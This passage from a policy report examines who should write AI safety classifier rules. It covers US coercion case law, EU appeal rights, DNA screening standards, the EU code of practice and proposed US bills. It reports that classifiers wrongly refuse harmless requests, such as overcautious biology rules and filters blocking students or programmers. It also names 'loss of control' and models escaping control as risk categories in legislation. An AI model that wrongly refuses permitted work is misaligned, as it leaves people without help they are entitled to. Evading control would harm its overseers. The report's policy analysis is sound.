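| Whether the filter or the model refused | A refusal code or standard message | Customers of some developer services |
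| Whether the classifier silently flags a subject | Its labels or scores | The company and testers it invites |
| Whether a refusal is a mistake or follows the policy | The full policy, with boundary examples | The company and sometimes a state body |
| Whether officials asked for the rule | Dated drafts and correspondence | The company and the officials |

OpenAI suspended its bans for UK AISI's testers, but independent researchers have no general right to the same treatment. To challenge a category, they most need the policy text. If challengers can't read it, a company can call any embarrassing refusal an error it will fix, and never have to defend the rule.

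Critics also need a way to argue about the rule once they know it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging hacking requests by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how serious the attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. A company and its critics could disagree about each property separately.

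Public criticism can soften a rule without removing the category. After complaints about Fable 5, Anthropic made its restrictions on building language models visible and narrowed its biology rules, but it kept both categories. Anthropic also chose which experts commented on the biology rules.

### Persuasion and coercion in US courts

American officials may criticise a company or ask it to change its rules, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court set out this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books. The publishers sued, and the Court treated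 the arrangement as unconstitutional censorship.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would be illegal coercion if true. Judges consider the official's words, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But in July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

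*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for users to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They needed to link a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's action against their own posts, and to show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure. Ordering the officials to stop might have changed nothing, because the platforms could have kept their rules.

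Later disputes show how a documented government demand can help a challenger. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said publicly that the Justice Department had demanded the removal, and the developer sued that December. He could cite her statement to link government pressure to the platform's decision, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs had been unable to do. Anthropic had similarly direct evidence when it won its San Francisco case against the Pentagon, but that case concerned punishment of the company and did not give users a right to object to a classifier.

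### What a refused user would have to prove

Suppose Fable 5's hacking classifier blocks a programmer's harmless debugging request. She would have a good argument that the government coerced Anthropic, because export controls had taken the model off the market until the company trained a new classifier. The other parts of her case would be harder to make.

The programmer would first have to show that the refusal violated her own rights. In *Murthy*, the Court rejected a broad claim by people who wanted to read what others had posted. Her position is better than theirs because she asked the question herself. But courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at an early stage of a case about the chatbot company Character.AI.

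Then she would have to show that the state caused this refusal. Anthropic already had hacking classifiers and a wide safety margin, and it has not published a list of requests that only the new classifier blocks. Her best evidence would be a record of Fable 5 answering the same question in the few days before it was withdrawn. Even then, a court order against the Commerce Department would not require Anthropic to loosen the filter.

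A user challenging the nuclear classifier would face a different difficulty. They could easily show that the NNSA helped write the rules, but nobody has shown that the agency threatened Anthropic.

If the government's role was undocumented, a user's claim would usually fail at the outset. If an official had phoned a company and asked it to add a sentence to its policy, the user would see only an ordinary refusal under the company's own rules. To make the company hand over its correspondence, she would normally need to give the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, and those facts would be in the correspondence. The *Murthy* plaintiffs gathered a record of about 26,000 pages and still lost. A freedom of information request might help, but the government can withhold classified material and some business secrets, and it has refused to release key documents about its AI testing framework.

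The company would be a stronger plaintiff, because it knows what officials said, but it may prefer to comply, as Anthropic did in June.

### Europe's appeal system

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms more formal rights. A hosting service, which stores material for its users, must give a statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its rules. The statement must identify the rule, the facts and any use of automation. On most online platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. The user can also go to a certified outside dispute body. The platform normally pays the fees but does not have to accept the result.

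Many of these challenges succeed. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures show that many mistakes go uncorrected until somebody complains, although, as with Anthropic's appeals, they are not error rates for all decisions.

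These rights fit chatbots badly. A company that stores users' chats might count as a hosting service, and would then probably have to give a user reasons for a ban. But refusing to answer is different from removing a user's post. The rights to complain internally and to go to an outside body apply only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, and a private chat does not. Public features, such as a store for customised chatbots, are more likely to be covered.

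ChatGPT's search function might come under a different part of the Act. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can impose extra duties on a search engine. Those duties include assessing risks, undergoing audits and giving approved researchers access to data. They would help someone investigate a category, but would not give a refused user an appeal.

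When an authority orders a service to act against illegal content, the Act also generally requires the service to tell the affected user about the order and how to contest it. This requirement doesn't apply if an agency instead informally helps a company write its own policy, because there is no order to disclose.

### Remedies now and remedies that need a new rule

| Objection to a co-developed classifier | What a person can do now | What would need a new rule |
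|---|---|---|
| The company wrongly banned me | Appeal to the company | A right to outside review wherever the user lives |
| The filter misread my question | Rephrase it or try another model; approved security users can send Anthropic a report | Reasons for a block and a human review |
| My work deserves an exemption | Apply, and reapply if refused | An appeal to someone other than the company |
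| The category is too broad | Test the filter, publish the results and lobby | A duty to publish categories and answer objections |
| The state caused the refusal | Request records, or sue with evidence of coercion | A public record of what each state body contributed |

A company could voluntarily adopt most of the measures in the last column, but users could not then insist on them. The public record would also have to cover advice that a company accepted willingly, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* prohibit only coercion. For a secret list such as the NNSA's, the record could name the agency, the subject and the date of each change without revealing any of the warning signs.

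## Who could write the policy, and what speaks for each?

A public record of state contributions would show users who wrote a rule, but not who should write it. Possible authors include the company that runs the model, an expert agency, an industry body, an independent standards body, a legislature or regulator, and a group of ordinary people brought together to deliberate.

### The company and its trade body

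A company knows its own model and sees its own traffic, so it can quickly discover that a rule is blocking the wrong people. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its overcautious biology rules about two months after launching Fable 5, which is faster than a legislature can usually change a law.

The company's incentives are the main problem. A jailbreak that makes the news hurts the company more than a filter that wrongly refuses a student, because the student bears most of the harm from the refusal. A company may also gain from restricting a category of requests, as Anthropic could from restricting help with building rival language models. A company's resistance to political pressure also varies. Anthropic defied the Pentagon over military use and lost government business, yet it complied with the export controls on Fable 5 within hours.

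An industry body can pool what several companies know about attackers, who can move to another model when one company bans them. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A common policy would also stop companies from competing for customers by loosening their filters. However, the largest companies would then be writing rules that smaller rivals might have to follow. Officials who wanted to add a category to the policy would need to persuade only one committee instead of six companies. The history of the shared terrorism database also suggests that outsiders would struggle to inspect the result.

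### Expert agencies

For some subjects, only a state agency has the necessary knowledge. Anthropic could not have written the NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs, because much of the relevant science is secret. That secrecy also makes the agency hard to hold to account, and its staff answer to a president who may have other reasons to pressure a company. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for EFF, calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best".

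Agencies also vary widely in expertise. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan, several times its budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write CAISI into law. That would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from directing its staff.

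### Independent standards for DNA screening

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA, and a few sequences would help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. DNA manufacturers therefore screen orders, much as a classifier screens questions. In 2009, several manufacturers agreed on a common protocol through a trade consortium. In 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, helped launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a separate organisation in Geneva that doesn't sell DNA or belong to a government.

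IBBIS works on screening standards and gives away software called the Common Mechanism, whose code anyone can inspect. The software first compares an order with known hazardous genes. It then looks for the closest match in public databases, in case the sequence comes from an organism that governments regulate. Finally, it checks flagged sequences against harmless ones, such as genes found in both dangerous and harmless microbes. This last step resembles the half of Anthropic's constitutions that describes harmless content. The manufacturer decides whether to fill the order.

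IBBIS also holds information that would be dangerous to publish. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers left the sensitive data with IBBIS, which gives applicants different levels of access. An AI standards body could hold boundary examples in virology the same way, so that outside scientists could challenge them without making them public.

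But IBBIS can't make anyone screen DNA orders. Manufacturers save money by skipping screening, and only a law or demand from large customers can remove that advantage. American rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, until an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the rules. DNA screening also suits an independent body unusually well, because governments had already published lists of dangerous organisms, and nobody has a comparable list of dangerous programming questions.

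### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. They published three drafts, and wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had refined its measures after comments on the second.

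CSET lists four risks that every company following the safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

The first draft also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, so the mandatory list became shorter as more people commented. Companies must still look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

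The code does not specify which questions a company must refuse. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company that signs will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, but it writes its own safety framework and decides who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a company must assign to its own people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. European law therefore sets the main subjects and requires the company to name people responsible for them, while the company chooses the boundary and threshold.

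The strongest argument for this process is that anyone could read the drafts and object before the rules applied. The American framework for reviewing new models is secret, and Axios reports that even the companies that took part now essentially have to rely on memory.

Europe's process is slow, though. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, nearly two years after drafting began (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and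 find another way to show that they do.

### What American bills would leave to companies

The main proposal in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped control. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form and any lawful federal government activity.

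Within those subjects, large developers would write and publish their own risk thresholds. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements after public comment, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the under secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The verifier would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. A filter that wrongly refused many biologists could still pass, since the bill sets no limit on wrong refusals. Companies could also redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published reports, which would presumably let them keep classifier policies secret.

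The bill's emergency powers could give the government more influence over those policies. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or allow it only with "specified safeguards". The order would have to describe any corrective action that could end the danger. The secretary could therefore demand a particular classifier, but only after naming a catastrophic risk and giving reasons.

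A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute could begin and end under this bill before any court reviewed the order.

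The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the controls on Fable 5, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a different reason for them, that foreign military intelligence might use the model.

Anthropic wrote a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only over a risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The list omits nuclear weapons, although Anthropic built its best-known shared safeguard for them. It also omits political manipulation, as 陈 (2026) points out in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*.

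Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. That would have protected the company in June, when it had to withdraw two models before officials had published any evidence. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available, and that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admits was "not precise enough".

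| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Mass-casualty and cyber weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and others that the company identifies |
| Who draws the detailed boundary | The developer, above federal minimum requirements | The developer | The developer, subject to the AI Office |
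| Who checks | Licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators without a licence | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court | The European Commission |

None of the three gives a state body the routine job of writing a classifier's detailed rules. The American texts are still proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027. Another House bill, from June, covers only the reporting of dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)).

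### Asking the public

Experts can estimate how many harmless questions a filter would refuse for each extra dangerous answer it stops. But deciding how many refusals are acceptable is a value judgement, and ordinary people have as good a claim as engineers to make it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to submit 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The software found two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups accepted.

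Polis measures this kind of agreement by multiplying together each group's share of support. In an invented example, a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. A statement with 98% and 30% scores only 0.29, although it would have 64% support overall if the groups were the same size. The method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also drops the questions on which people disagree most. For example, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty first, and both failed.

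Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two texts overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of Claude 3.

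OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers, compared their views with its published rules, and changed some of the rules. It rejected other suggestions, including one to let its models write political content tailored to particular groups. In both experiments, the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Neither experiment asked people to decide what a model should refuse to say about virology or weapons physics, and they could hardly have decided that without seeing dangerous material.

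### The six authors compared

| Author | Expertise | Access to secrets | Accountability | Resistance to political pressure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | High on models, uneven on weapons | Its own traffic, few state secrets | To owners and customers | Varies with what it could lose | Days to weeks |
| Expert agency | High in its own field | Best | To ministers, with little public view | Low | Months |
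| Industry body | High, from several companies | Whatever members share | To members | Moderate | Months |
| Standards body | Good if it can recruit | Whatever others entrust to it | Open texts, but no voters | Fairly high if no single donor dominates | Months to years |
| Legislature or regulator | Mostly borrowed | Can demand some | Highest | Low, though pressure is more visible | Years |
| Public deliberation | Low at first | None | Represents people, but nobody answers for the result | High, unless the organiser steers it | Weeks to months |

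These ratings are judgements based on a few cases. The NNSA and Anthropic took about sixteen months to produce a nuclear classifier, but an agency that already had a list might need much less time.

Which tests matter most also depends on the decision. Choosing which subjects to cover, such as nuclear weapons, requires no secret information and little speed, but it can restrict what millions of people may ask, so accountability should come first. Writing technical warning signs requires expertise and access to secrets. Responding to a new jailbreak depends mostly on speed. A single author would do some of these jobs badly, which is the main reason to divide the work.

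### A divided model on three subjects

Suppose a legislature decided which subjects the policy covers and what it excludes, and an expert agency supplied the technical indicators. The company would build and run the classifier. A separate body would test it and publish the results, and another would hear appeals. Someone would still have to set the classifier's threshold. The company could do this within a public limit on wrong refusals, and the testers could check how often the classifier wrongly refuses requests and how often it wrongly allows them.

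Nuclear weapon design suits this arrangement best. Congress could define the subject in a sentence and exclude nuclear energy, medicine and policy. The NNSA already has the indicators. Testing is harder because most people qualified to judge the list of indicators work or used to work for the agency or its laboratories. The appeals body would need security clearances, and might be unable to explain its decisions to the people who appealed. If the classifier flagged users without telling them, the testers could appeal on their behalf. They would run about 3,000 ordinary nuclear questions through the classifier and challenge any indicator that flagged some of those questions.

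The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for public information would also be hard to apply here. A model might combine facts from 50 published papers into a design that none of them contains. Lawyers could argue that such a design is not available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", but the classifier would have to judge this while the model was writing.

The boundary for software vulnerabilities moves too fast for a statute, because under Anthropic's July policy it can shift whenever a competitor releases a model. Congress could define the broad subject and protect people's work on their own software, but someone else would have to update the rest.

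Choosing the agency is also awkward. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about software flaws, but it uses some of them to spy on foreign networks and might prefer that models not help people find the ones it uses. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, has no such conflict, though private companies have much of the best knowledge. After a serious jailbreak, the company would have to change the filter first and let the testers review the change afterwards. Because the appeals body couldn't hear every programmer with a blocked request, it could take test cases, in which a group of users submits refused requests and argues that the rule behind them is wrong.

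The division works worst for political persuasion. Legislators would be setting limits on speech that could remove them from office, and in the United States those limits would soon face a free speech challenge. No agency has a secret list of dangerous arguments, and any agency that claimed to have one would deserve suspicion. A classifier that reads a single request can't easily tell a campaign volunteer from a covert foreign operation, because both may ask for a persuasive leaflet about taxes.

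The EU code avoids part of this problem because it treats manipulation, especially at large scale, as a risk of the whole model and does not list forbidden messages. A legislature could also write a much narrower rule, such as one against false information about when and where to vote, which election officials can check. Beyond that, any safeguard that a state helps to write should probably not cover political persuasion. Companies could still have their own rules, and public deliberation might improve them, but a method like the one in the 2023 experiment would drop the most divisive statements, which matter most in politics.

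### Proposals to keep a safeguard within its scope

A closed list would name every subject that the safeguard covers and let only the legislature add another. China's standard for chatbots leaves its list open, because one of its 31 risks is any other content that the law prohibits. The definition in the FRONTIER Act is much tighter, and the under secretary could not add to it. The objection to a closed list is that dangers change. In 2026, Congress's investigators got plans for an attack with explosives from popular chatbots, and conventional explosives are not among the weapons in the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft, telling Hashim that federal rules which replace state laws should be able to "evolve in time". The law could let a regulator add a subject for a few months, after which the addition would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it.

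When a rule has an expiry date, whoever wants to keep it must make the case for renewal. The final emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would last 90 days, and each renewal would need fresh findings. But officials can come to treat renewal as routine, as with Europe's "temporary" rules on scanning private messages, which now run until 2028. Legislators can also drop the expiry date. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but the override in the July bill has no end date.

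A classifier may keep blocking questions in a category after its developers delete that category from the written policy. An expiry clause would therefore have to require retraining, followed by a test showing that the classifier no longer blocks those questions.

A public log would record each state request and what the company did about it. Officials could evade it by making suggestions over the phone. They could also fairly object that an entry about an unpatched software flaw might help attackers, so some entries would have to be published late. The log would work better if companies also had to record requests and could not act on unrecorded ones. A court or auditor could then compare the two records to find anything one side left out.

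A ban on reusing flagged data would stop an agency from searching conversations flagged by a nuclear classifier for, say, immigration offences or leaks to journalists. The strongest objection comes from cases like Tumbler Ridge, where staff may see signs that someone plans to kill. Few people would want the ban to prevent a warning, so it would need an exception for imminent danger, and officials would then press for a broad reading of "imminent". Companies also need some flagged conversations to correct the classifier. The ban would have to be in law because a company's own promise couldn't override a warrant. Prompt deletion would protect users better than either a promise or a law.

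The last proposal is to require approval from a second state, similar to Apple's two-jurisdiction rule for abuse images. Close allies might approve each other's requests, and the second state would need access to the AI model to test it. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it is uncertain whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

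An international body could eventually write the policy. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. The US government has the most influence over the leading American companies, but it opposes international regulation of AI and would probably not take part.
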